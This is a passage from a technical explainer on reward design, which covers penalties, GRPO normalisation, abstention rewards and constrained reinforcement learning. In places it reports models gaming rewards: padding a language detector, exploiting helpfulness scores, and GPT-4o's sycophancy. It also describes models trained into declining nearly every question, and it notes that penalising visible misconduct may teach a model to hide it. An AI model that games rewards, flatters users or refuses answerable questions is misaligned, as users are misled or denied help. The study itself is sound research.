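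Carmel and Katz use examples labelled by people to decide where penalties go, and Wu and Lin use records of human behaviour. Neufeld writes the norms in a formal logic and uses a theorem prover to check whether each action breaks them. In the Pac-Man example, the norms require benevolence, state that eating a person is not benevolent, and count a frightened ghost as a person. The penalty for eating the ghost follows from these statements, so someone who disagrees with it can see which statement to dispute.

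Neufeld also argues that the size of the penalty does not matter, proving that the policies which best avoid violations are the same for any size. But if the agent adds the penalty to its other rewards, the weight on the penalty must still exceed a threshold. The size is irrelevant only if the agent always puts avoiding violations first and uses the task reward to choose among the remaining actions. In the Pac-Man test, both approaches produced the same results.

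The theorem prover has difficulty with norms that apply only after another norm has been broken. Suppose a robot should go round a flower bed but, if it does cross, should at least step between the flowers. Neufeld's system forbids stepping on the flowers and stepping between them, and penalises both equally, so a robot that crosses anyway has no incentive to spare the flowers.

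## Added rewards in the training of language models

Developers of language models add bonuses and penalties in much the same way as designers of robots and game-playing programs. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this in reinforcement learning terms. The state is the prompt and the tokens written so far, each action is the choice of the next token, and an episode is one complete answer. The model usually receives its only reward at the end, and the discount factor is commonly 1.

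Training a language model therefore avoids two complications that affected the courier robot. Choosing a token always has the same result, whereas the robot could slip into the flower bed, and a penalty at the end of a long answer counts in full. But when thousands of choices share a single score, it is especially hard to tell which of them led to it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes alternatives that score each step of the reasoning or even each token.

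The score can come from a fixed rule that compares the answer with a known solution or runs a program against a set of tests. It can also come from a reward model, a neural network that predicts which answers people would prefer. Developers can also use another language model to judge the answer.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published the reward formulas for its reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). An early version, R1-Zero, learned from the equally weighted sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward for putting its reasoning between set markers. For the final version, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language and scores from two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It scored the answer to each general prompt for either helpfulness or safety, but not both. An answer therefore couldn't make up for unsafe content by being more helpful, but the model also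 lost no reward for answering a safety prompt unhelpfully.

### When it pays to answer

If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, guessing costs nothing, and the model has no reason to admit that it doesn't know. A developer who wants fewer false answers can give +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −c for a wrong answer. The choice is then like that of the self-driving car that could stay parked or risk a crash. A model with probability p of being right expects p − (1 − p)c from answering, which is better than declining when

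p > c / (1 + c)

| Penalty c | Chance of being right above which answering pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 20 | 95% |
| 100 | 99% |

If declining earns d instead of 0, the threshold becomes (c + d) / (1 + c). *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) tests an extreme case, in which declining and answering correctly both earn 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. The threshold is then 100%, and even a model that is certain of its answer gains nothing by giving it. A model could therefore maximise this reward by declining every question.

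After training that rewarded correct answers and refusals equally, and wrong answers less, a model called Qwen3-8B declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, and 27.5% of those in GPQA, a test of advanced science. Its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. The paper's explanation is that the model can earn the reward most easily, with little change in behaviour, by keeping its confident correct answers and declining the rest. This makes sense if the training also holds the model close to its starting policy. Correct answers and refusals then keep their relative frequency while wrong answers become rarer. A model that starts out right 60% of the time on a question, wrong 30% and declining 10% would end up near 86% right and 14% declining.

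Another option is to reward declining only when it is the correct response. In *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), a reply of "No Answer" earns 1 if the question has no answer and 0 if it has one, and the required format earns another 0.5. Someone has to label the unanswerable questions in advance. The reward also doesn't discourage guessing when a question has an answer the model doesn't know, because a wrong guess and a refusal both earn 0.

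### Training with different penalties

Telling a model about a penalty for wrong answers, instead of training it with one, may not be enough to make it decline questions. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested eleven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2. The prompts allowed the models to decline and stated a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 for a wrong answer. The models typically declined less than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 25, a model that answers everything and is wrong 10% of the time averages −1.6 per question, while one that always declines gets 0.

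The researchers then added the penalty to the training reward. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 80,000 logic puzzles about islanders who are either knights, who always tell the truth, or knaves, who always lie. The solver has to work out who is which from the islanders' statements.

| Penalty c | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | wrong on about 15% of puzzles, almost never declines |
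| 1, 2 or 5 | wrong on less than 2%, declines 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones |
| 10 | wrong on less than 1% |
| 20 | declines everything |

The model trained at c = 10 nearly got stuck declining puzzles, as the one at c = 20 did. Around step 80 it was declining 97% of even the easy puzzles, but by step 300 this had fallen to 10%. A model that has just begun to learn is seldom right often enough to meet the 91% threshold at c = 10, so declining is the better choice until it improves. At c = 20 the threshold is 95%, and the model never recovered, probably for the same reason that the inexperienced courier robot stayed in its depot.

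The penalty for a malformed answer was half the penalty for a wrong one, so the two rose together. If the malformed-answer penalty had stayed at 0.5 while the wrong-answer penalty was 10, a model that had not yet learned to decline could have avoided most of the penalty by giving malformed answers.

Mohamadi and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on difficult problems from MATH, a standard mathematics test. The last three columns below show each trained model's score after subtracting c points for every wrong answer, with a different value of c in each column.

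| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Score at c = 0 | Score at c = 1 | Score at c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 88.6 | 77.2 | −25.4 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | 87.6 | 81.4 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 62.9 | 60.1 | 35.4 |

Each model scores best at the penalty it trained with. The first increase in the penalty removed nearly half of the wrong answers and only one percentage point of correct ones. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 removed another 3.5 points of wrong answers but also 24.7 points of correct ones, so about 88% of the answers the model gave up were right. Giving them up still improved the score at c = 10, where answers must be right at least 91% of the time to break even. But a developer who sets c that high without considering wrong answers that harmful will lose many correct answers.

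Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one model that adapts to whatever penalty the prompt states, by varying the penalty between 0 and 10 during training and including it in the prompt. The share of questions the model declined varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained models. A model trained on the average penalty of 3.6 did slightly better overall.

A system can query the most cautious model first and pass any question it declines to a less cautious one. On MATH, a chain of five models ending with the one trained at c = 0 answered 90.0% of questions correctly, using an average of 1.58 queries per question. The other 10.0% were answered wrongly, so most of the errors that declining had avoided returned. When the chain stopped before the last model, 88.5% of questions were answered correctly, 6.9% were answered wrongly and 4.6% were left unanswered.

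### Normalisation within a group of answers

Many developers use an algorithm called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, which changes how much the size of a penalty matters. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, 16 of them in the case of DeepSeek-R1. Each answer with reward r then receives the training signal

A = (r − mean) / spread

where the mean and the spread (the standard deviation) come from the rewards in that group. Training makes answers with a positive signal more likely and those with a negative signal less likely. Unlike Pop-Art, which kept rewards the same size relative to one another, this rescales the rewards separately for every question.

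When every answer is either right or wrong, the size of the penalty cancels out. Suppose right answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn −c, and let q be the share of the group that is right. The formula gives right answers a signal of √((1 − q)/q) and wrong answers a signal of −√(q/(1 − q)), neither of which depends on c. If 4 of 16 answers are right, the signals are +1.73 and −0.58 whether the penalty is 1 or 1,000. A larger penalty therefore leaves the training unchanged, though the developer may believe it teaches the model to avoid mistakes.

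Once the model can decline, c matters again. With one answer of each kind in the group, the signals are as follows:

| Penalty c | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.41 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| 1 | +1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |
| 10 | +0.81 | +0.60 | −1.41 |
| 100 | +0.72 | +0.70 | −1.41 |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 moves the signal for declining from 0 to +0.60. The signal for a wrong answer changes much less and cannot fall below −1.41 in this group. At a penalty of 100, training encourages declining almost as strongly as answering correctly.

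The penalty's size has this effect only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and refusals. If a group contains only wrong answers and refusals, the refusals receive a positive signal that is equally strong for any c above 0. If it contains only right answers and refusals, the refusals receive a negative signal.

This can move the threshold away from where the developer set it. If the model declines in 15 of 16 answers to a question and attempts one, a right attempt receives +3.87 and a wrong one −3.87, whatever the penalty c. On average, training then favours attempts only if the chance of being right is above 50%. The developer's intended threshold would be about 9% with c set to 0.1, and 90% with c set to 9.

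*KARL* (2026) reports that early in training with fixed three-way rewards, groups containing only wrong answers and refusals dominated what the model learned about declining. This drove the model into what the paper calls an "abstention trap" before it could find the correct answers. A smaller penalty would not weaken the signal from such groups, because the size of the penalty cancels out within them.

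A simple variant called Dr.GRPO subtracts the mean but leaves out the division. The lone attempt then receives +0.94 if it is right and −0.94c if it is wrong, which restores the threshold of c / (1 + c). Mohamadi and colleagues used Dr.GRPO for their logic puzzles. It kept the penalties at their intended size but did not prevent the collapse at c = 20.

### What the reward for declining changes

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) kept the division and still found that the choice of reward made a large difference. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, and they varied the reward for declining to answer. Before training, the model answered 48.8% of the questions correctly and 43.5% wrongly.

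| Reward for declining | Chance above which answering pays | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The first row shows the ordinary right-or-wrong reward, which treats a refusal as a mistake. It gave the highest accuracy and almost eliminated refusals. Making refusals neutral halved the wrong answers but lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. Going from neutral to a bonus for refusing was a worse tradeoff, since it reduced correct answers by 6.1 points and wrong answers by only 3.6.

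Wei and colleagues prefer the neutral reward because the model trained with it scores best on their main measure, accuracy minus the share of wrong answers. That measure is the same as the neutral training reward, so it favours that model. If a refusal is worth half a point to the user, the model trained with the bonus scores 51.6 and the neutral one 49.2. The developer therefore has to decide what a refusal is worth in order to judge which model is better.

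The loss of accuracy was larger on harder questions. On MuSiQue, a test whose questions require several steps of reasoning, the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward answered 26.1% correctly and 73.7% wrongly. With the neutral reward, these figures fell to 15.0% and 15.9%. A model that is right about a quarter of the time should decline most such questions under a 50% threshold. The model trained with the neutral reward did so, but the questions it declined included some it could have answered. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than the 12.5% measured before training.

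Wei and colleagues also tried a reward based on what the model seemed to know. Before training, they gave the model 256 attempts at each training question, and if every attempt failed, declining to answer that question earned a reward of 1. This didn't improve on the simpler three-way reward. They suggest that the test results went out of date because the model's knowledge changed as it trained. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also finds, across several models and datasets, that the reward for "I don't know" directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and false answers.

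### Length and format

When developers add up several rewards and normalise the total within a group of answers, any reward that all the answers earn equally cancels out. This is harmless for a format reward if every answer already has the right format. But if all the answers tie on the main reward, normalisation scales up the differences in the added reward, so even a tiny one produces a full-strength training signal.

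Suppose all four answers in a group are wrong, and a small length penalty subtracts 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 from their rewards. After normalisation within the group, the shortest answer has a signal of +1.34 and the longest −1.34. Penalties a hundred times larger would produce the same signals. A developer may have chosen the small weight so that accuracy would come first, but on the hardest questions, where the model might need to think for longer, the penalty trains it to give shorter wrong answers.

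The length of a model's answers can matter a great deal for accuracy. As DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to solve mathematics problems, its answers grew longer without any reward for length. Late in training, DeepSeek raised the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and the model's answer length and performance both jumped.

*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) notes that opposing rewards can partly cancel in the total, which shrinks the spread and turns small, random differences into large signals. If correct answers earn 1 more but lose 0.95 for their length, they end up only 0.05 ahead, and minor differences in length can decide which answers the training favours. The paper also notes that the reward with the largest scale dominates the shared spread.

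Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe in *GDPO* how normalising the total reward loses information. Suppose an answer can earn 1 for being correct and 1 for being short enough, and the group has two answers. If one earns 0 and the other 1, the signals are the same as if one earned 0 and the other 2, so an answer that meets both goals is reinforced no more strongly than one that meets a single goal. Leaving out the division solves this example, but Liu and colleagues found that many different combinations of rewards still produced the same signals in larger groups. When they trained a model to use software tools, the version without division learned to make correct calls but failed to learn the required format.

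One alternative to ordinary GRPO normalises each reward separately within the group of answers to each question, adds the results, and then normalises again across all the questions in the batch. The two methods were compared on mathematics, using one reward for accuracy and one for staying within a length limit. The accuracy reward began to fall after about 400 training steps with GRPO but kept rising with separate normalisation. With separate normalisation, accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, was up to 6.3% higher for one small model and 2.3% higher for another, and more of the answers stayed within the limit.

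Separate normalisation also removes the original differences in scale between rewards. A reward that runs from −3 to 3 counts no more than one that runs from 0 to 1, so the developer has to set priorities by weighting the rewards afterwards. Liu and colleagues found that an easy reward can dominate even with these weights. A short answer is easier to write than a correct one, so a model may optimise the length reward first unless the weight on accuracy is very large.

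What worked better was to pay the easy reward only when the answer also met the harder goal, much as multiplying the two scores would:

| Answer | Rewards added | Length reward only if correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct but too long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong but short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and too long | 0 | 0 |

The condition also means that every answer in an all-wrong group earns 0, so the model no longer learns to be brief on problems it cannot solve. Models trained this way did better on the most important goal than models trained with a larger weight on that goal, and small adjustments to the weights then worked more as intended.

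### Reasoning in one language

R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within the same piece of reasoning, which made it hard to read. DeepSeek therefore added a language-consistency reward to the later model, equal to

words in the target language / all words

To measure how a reward for language consistency affected performance, DeepSeek trained a smaller model of 7 billion parameters with and without it. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. The reward kept consistency stable, left performance on mathematics about the same, and slightly lowered performance on coding. DeepSeek accepted this loss because people prefer text they can read. The effect on the full-sized model could differ, since the comparison covered only the smaller one.

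*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 still mixed languages despite the reward for language consistency, and questioned whether developers should try to stop it. Restricting models to reasoning in Latin or Chinese script significantly improved their performance on questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. For users who ask questions in these languages, a reward for reasoning in the same language may reduce accuracy.

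*Think Natively* (2025) reports a more extreme case of the same conflict in M-Thinker, a small model trained with rewards for accuracy, for answering in the language of the question and for reasoning that matched its English reasoning. When the researchers removed the language reward, accuracy improved, but the model answered every question in English.

Unlike DeepSeek's formula, M-Thinker's language reward is all or nothing and depends on an automatic language detector. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) found that the model often produced poor reasoning full of Chinese and English words when a stronger model judged how well its reasoning matched the English version. The paper concludes that the model learned to include just enough of the target language to pass the detector while relying on its stronger languages for the rest. A reward for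 the share of words in the target language avoids this loophole, because each further word in that language raises the reward. It could still reward padding, since adding a hundred words of filler in the target language to a hundred-word answer could raise the share from 80% to 90%.

In the same way, penalising misconduct that a grader can see may teach a model to hide it.

### Helpfulness scores and user feedback

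A reward model's mistakes are harder to foresee than a language detector's, because a reward model is trained to predict a person's overall judgement rather than to check one property. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists length, politeness, formatting and agreement with the user among the features that language models exaggerate because these features tend to accompany high scores.

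When DeepSeek collected 66,000 pairs of answers to train its helpfulness reward model, it kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length overall so that the model would not simply learn to favour long ones. Training a language model on the helpfulness score still went wrong if it continued for too long. In one run, the score rose while the language model's performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, declined.

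To keep the model from learning to exploit preference-based rewards, DeepSeek used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage. During this stage, the model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well responses match people's preferences, rose from 62.1 to 87.6, and its results in mathematics and coding improved slightly. Using an imperfect reward briefly can thus bring much of its benefit before the model learns to exploit it. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks, where it could check the answers by rule.

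OpenAI reported a larger failure in 2025 with an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which it rolled out on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the models' behaviour. An update to GPT‑4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. An earlier OpenAI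 statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

An apparently useful reward could do this through a threshold like the one for the flower bed. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and users' ratings score the flattering answer 0.5 higher. The flattering answer has the higher total once the weight on the ratings exceeds 0.6. Below that weight the ratings may look harmless, but another change that weakens the main reward lowers the threshold.

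OpenAI has not published the weights or a test of the new reward on its own. The update also changed the use of memory and included newer data, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. The ratings therefore probably contributed to the sycophancy, but the evidence does not establish how much.

Before the launch, the results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new version. But such trials partly measure the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had added to the training reward, so a model that had learned to win approval through flattery could be expected to do well in them. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to launch. It has since said that it will treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for delaying a launch.

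A year later, OpenAI disclosed a similar but less harmful case. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%, and it kept rising with later models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces much of this to a reward for the "Nerdy" personality, an option for users who wanted playful answers. Responses with that personality made up only 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of the word, nearly 80 times the rate in other responses.

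To find the cause, OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin" and checked how each reward scored them. The reward for the Nerdy personality favoured the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI had intended it to encourage a playful style, but metaphors about goblins happened to score well. The habit also spread to answers without the personality, so withdrawing the option was not enough. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training before OpenAI found the cause, so for that model OpenAI had to add an instruction about goblins to Codex, its coding tool.

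## Letting a constraint set the size of the penalty

In most of the examples so far, the designer picked the size of a bonus or penalty and then found out how the agent behaved. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead states how often a bad event may happen, such as one flower-bed entry in ten trips, and the algorithm searches for a penalty that produces that rate. Ethical embedding also calculates its own weight, but it must solve the task before the agent starts to learn, whereas a constrained algorithm adjusts the penalty during learning.

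### The multiplier update

The designer supplies the original reward r and a cost c, which is 1 when the bad event happens and 0 otherwise. The agent should then find the policy that

maximises J_R subject to J_C ≤ d

where J_R is the expected return, J_C is the expected total cost and d is the limit. The most common approach, the Lagrangian method, combines the two into one quantity:

J_R − λ(J_C − d)

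The number λ, called the Lagrange multiplier, is never negative. Since λd does not depend on what the agent does, the agent in effect learns from r − λc, the original reward with an ordinary penalty of λ. After each round of learning, the algorithm corrects the penalty:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(measured cost − d))

Here η is a small step size. The penalty grows while bad events occur more often than the limit allows and shrinks while they occur less often.

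The courier robot's detour carries a 10% chance of slipping into the flower bed. Suppose the limit is one entry in ten trips, so d = 0.1, with η = 0.1 and λ starting at 0. At first the robot takes the short route and enters the bed on every trip, which exceeds the limit by 0.9, so λ rises by 0.09 per update. After 39 updates λ is 3.51, just past the threshold of 3.44, and the detour becomes the better route. The robot now enters the bed on one trip in ten, exactly the limit, so on average λ stops rising. It stays far below 59.05, the value at which the robot would not leave the depot.

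The final λ also measures how much the average return would rise if the limit were loosened. A penalty of 3.44 on step 2 has a discounted value of 3.10, so allowing one more entry in every ten trips would raise the average return per trip by about 0.31.

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) points out that large fixed penalties can leave the agent stuck early in training. Starting the penalty at zero also helps avoid this. It gives the agent time to practise, like the gradually increasing collision penalty that Knox and colleagues suggested for self-driving cars.

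### Why the penalty oscillates

Suppose the limit is two entries in ten trips. The detour leads to one entry in ten and the short route to ten in ten, so neither matches the limit. While the robot takes the detour, λ falls by 0.01 per update. Once λ drops below 3.44, the robot returns to the short route and λ rises by 0.08. The robot therefore spends about one update in nine on the short route, and its average over training is exactly two entries in ten. At any given moment, though, it uses one route for every trip, so a designer who stops training while it is using the short route gets a robot that always crosses the bed.

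Slow learning makes the swings larger. If the robot needs 50 updates to change its route, λ climbs to 7.44 before the robot responds and then takes 400 updates to fall back to 3.44. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain this in terms of control engineering. The multiplier is a running sum of past violations, so it keeps growing until the cost has fallen to the limit, and by then it is too large. Their remedy, borrowed from industrial controllers, sets the penalty from three quantities:

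λ = max(0, K_P × current excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × recent rise in cost)

The first term disappears as soon as the excess does, and the last term responds to a rising cost before the cost reaches the limit. In a simulated robot task, this version damped the oscillations and greatly reduced violations. However, *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between this controller and the ordinary update, even after considerable tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a more general controller that also estimates outside disturbances and includes both earlier updates as special cases.

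The newest proposal comes from Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They note that for a policy held fixed, the mathematically exact multiplier is zero when the cost is below the limit and the largest allowed value when it is above. They replace this switch with a smooth response:

λ = β × (average cost + weighted average cost − limit)

between zero and a maximum. The weighted average gives more weight to the runs with the highest penalised returns, which are the runs the agent is likely to imitate. Because the formula counts the cost twice, the penalty starts at about half the limit if high-scoring runs cost as much as the others, so the agent meets resistance before it breaks the limit. On HASARD, a benchmark in which agents act from camera images, the method earned more reward than the human baseline in 6 of 18 settings while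 keeping the average cost within the limit.

### A fixed penalty that starts at the limit

A designer can also enforce a limit without a changing multiplier, by keeping the penalty's weight fixed and applying it only to the excess:

J_R − λ × max(0, J_C − d)

With a limit of two entries in ten and any λ above 3.44, the courier's best policy is to choose routes at random, taking the short one on one trip in nine. Crossing more often would add more penalty than reward, and crossing less often would give up reward without reducing the penalty.

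*CSPO* (2026) explains that smooth penalties, such as the square of the excess, generally match the constrained problem exactly only as their weight goes to infinity. With a squared penalty of weight 100, the courier's best policy would enter the bed on about 21.5% of trips instead of 20%. Very large weights would reduce this gap but make learning noisier and the agent overly cautious.

Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, nevertheless chose a squared penalty for agents that explore as widely as possible within a limit. They object that guarantees for multiplier methods often concern the average over all the policies seen in training, which nobody deploys and in which caution in some policies offsets violations by others. Their method has a guarantee for the final policy, which the courier's designer lacked.

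Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, trained a language model with the first kind of penalty, applied to the amount by which the average harmfulness score exceeds a limit. They prove that this excess is at most ε if λ is at least the maximum reward divided by ε, though in practice they use a moderate λ. Human judges preferred their model's answers in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They had also replaced the model that scores harmfulness, so this result cannot be attributed to the penalty alone. During training, the penalty switches fully on when the average crosses the limit and fully off when it falls back, the switching that Yu and colleagues set out to remove.

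### Moral conduct in text games

*Ethics in Action* (Li, Devidze and colleagues, 2024) applied the multiplier update to the Jiminy Cricket text games. Its agent learns to predict both the game points and the immoral acts that will follow from each action, and λ sets the weight of the second prediction. The paper used the games' human labels but counted every immoral act as 1, however serious.

Their main argument is that foresight can help an agent avoid worse acts later. The artificial conscience that Hendrycks and colleagues tested subtracts a fixed amount from the Q-value of an immoral action, whatever that action leads to. Suppose a player can steal a key now or break down three doors later. The conscience rules out the theft, leaving the player with only worse options at the doors. An agent that predicts later immoral acts can compare one wrong with three and steal the key.

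Li and colleagues illustrate this with a diagram but do not test it separately. The advantage comes from predicting later costs rather than from adjusting λ, and a far-sighted agent trained with an ordinary penalty in its reward also predicts those costs.

In *Zork1* and *Witness*, the unconstrained agent scored more points but committed more immoral acts than the constrained one. In *Suspect*, the constrained agent behaved better and scored the same. Li and colleagues also compared an adaptive multiplier that started at 5 or 10 with a conscience fixed at 5 or 10. The choice of value affected conduct more in the fixed version, and they conclude that the adaptive version depends less on a good initial guess.

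The evidence for this is limited. The two agents used different learning algorithms, and each result comes from three training runs. The multiplier λ also changed slowly. With a step size of 0.0001, it would have risen by only 1.5 over the 15,000 training steps if predicted immorality had exceeded the limit by an average of 1. Unless predicted immorality was far above the limit, the two multipliers never came close to each other, and something else must explain their similar results. Another version of the agent, which adjusted the step size automatically, reduced immoral acts in *Witness* with both starting values of λ, but in *Moonmist* it worked well only when λ started at 10.

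### Fixed penalties compared with constraints

The usual objection to fixed penalties is that they are hard to tune. In Ant-Circle, a task for a simulated four-legged robot, *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) reports that agents with a penalty of 1 pursued reward while violating the constraint enormously, and agents with a penalty of 5 never learned to earn any reward. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) puts the constraint on performance instead, requiring a minimum speed while minimising the power a robot uses. Agents trained with an adaptive weight generally stayed closer to the target speed, and used less power, than those trained with fixed weights.

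But these comparisons do not show how a carefully chosen fixed penalty would do. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, gave fixed penalties a better chance. For each of eight simulated robot tasks they trained agents with 25 penalties between 0.1 and 10, and picked the best one for each of two limits. They compared it with the ordinary multiplier update and with the controller from Stooke and colleagues, using ten training runs per setting. Their averages give the following counts:

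| Method | Met the limit (of 16 settings) | Highest return among methods that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed penalty | 9 | 2 |
| Ordinary multiplier update | 12 | 7 |
| Controller | 9 | 6 |

No method met the limit in the remaining setting. The fixed penalty had the highest return in PointCircle with a limit of 10 (43.4, against 42.4 and 41.3 for the two adaptive methods) and in HalfCheetah with a limit of 400 (4,089, against 2,940 and 3,366). In Ant with a limit of 25, however, its return was −2,602, while both adaptive methods had returns above 3,300.

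Even the wins are uncertain. In HalfCheetah, the fixed penalty's average cost was 284 with a standard deviation of 428, so some runs must have gone well over the limit. An adaptive method avoids the sweep, which needed 250 training runs per task. But Spoor and colleagues conclude that none of the three methods is best in every case. The best method often changes with the limit, even within one task.

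Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers should not use fixed penalties for requirements they cannot compromise on. In one example, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class must be at least 70%. None of 20 penalties, spread over six orders of magnitude, came within a percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for the multiplier, 15 reached it. Accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the penalty that came closest. They concede that a finer search might have found a suitable penalty, and they accept penalties for mild preferences and for quantities with no clear threshold.

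Another of their arguments applies only partly to reinforcement learning. They argue that in some problems every fixed penalty leads to one extreme or the other, so none gives the best solution within the limit. Spoor and colleagues cite a proof that the multiplier approach can, in principle, solve constrained reinforcement learning problems exactly. For the courier with a limit of two entries in ten, the right penalty is 3.44, but as with the gardener's limit on crossings, it doesn't determine how often to take each route.

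Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, added constraints to GRPO, the algorithm that normalises rewards within a group of answers. They trained a small model that plans a car's path from camera images, and required it to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction in 99% of cases. The benchmark's score runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 for any scene in which the car breaks one of these rules or ignores a traffic light.

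| Training | Real scenes | Synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Benchmark score as the reward | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| Better of two sets of hand-chosen weights | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Constraints with GRPO | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| Constraints with PPO, an older algorithm | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Training with hand-chosen weights made the model worse, and so did training on the benchmark score, which doesn't reward breaking fewer rules. Training with constraints improved the model, though it made somewhat less progress along the route. However, the researchers tried only two sets of weights, compared with 25 penalties in the robot study. The constrained model also missed its limits on the real test scenes, staying on the drivable area in 92.8% of cases instead of 99%. Ramirez and colleagues warn that a model can satisfy a limit on its training data and break it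 on new data.

The multiplier worked well with GRPO only when the researchers normalised the reward and each cost separately before weighting them. When they combined the signals before normalising, the constraint on staying in the drivable area missed its target even with almost the maximum weight. Dividing by the spread of the combined signal had changed the effect of every weight.

Girgis and colleagues also trained language models on school mathematics, with short answers as the main reward and correctness as a constraint. Their 7-billion-parameter model answered 88.7% of problems correctly, using 257 tokens on average. A model trained with GDPO, Liu and colleagues' separate normalisation method, used only 127 tokens but answered 76.8% correctly. Constrained PPO was slightly more accurate than both, at 89.1%, but used 328 tokens.

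### Separate rewards, weighted afterwards

Like the agent that learned to bluff in Coup, many constrained agents learn separate Q-values, here for the task reward and the cost, and choose the action with the highest

Q_R − λQ_C

The designer can then see how much reward and how many violations the agent expects, and can change λ without relabelling any experience.

*Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) trained robots with a fixed λ, which sped up computation and encouraged exploration. The researchers adjusted λ only at test time, and the robots then committed fewer violations than in training. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies an adaptive multiplier to models that have finished training. For comparison, the researchers tested fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000 to find the largest that left the models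 with more than 75% of their unpenalised return. It was 1 in a simple navigation task and 30 in two robot tasks, so a weight that suits one task can be too large for another. The adaptive multiplier peaked at a quarter to just under half of this maximum, mostly within the first three episodes, and then slowly declined.

Weighting afterwards can go wrong because each Q-value predicts what will happen if the agent keeps acting as it did in training. If a new λ changes the agent's later choices, those predictions may be wrong. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) avoids this by training a policy that takes λ as an input, so that the agent learns what to do at every weight. λ can then keep adjusting after training. A courier trained this way, with a limit of two entries in ten, would cross the flower bed, take detours while λ fell, and then cross again, making about one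 crossing in nine trips. The swings in λ that spoiled the final policy earlier would therefore produce the right mixture of crossings and detours.

### What the designer still has to decide

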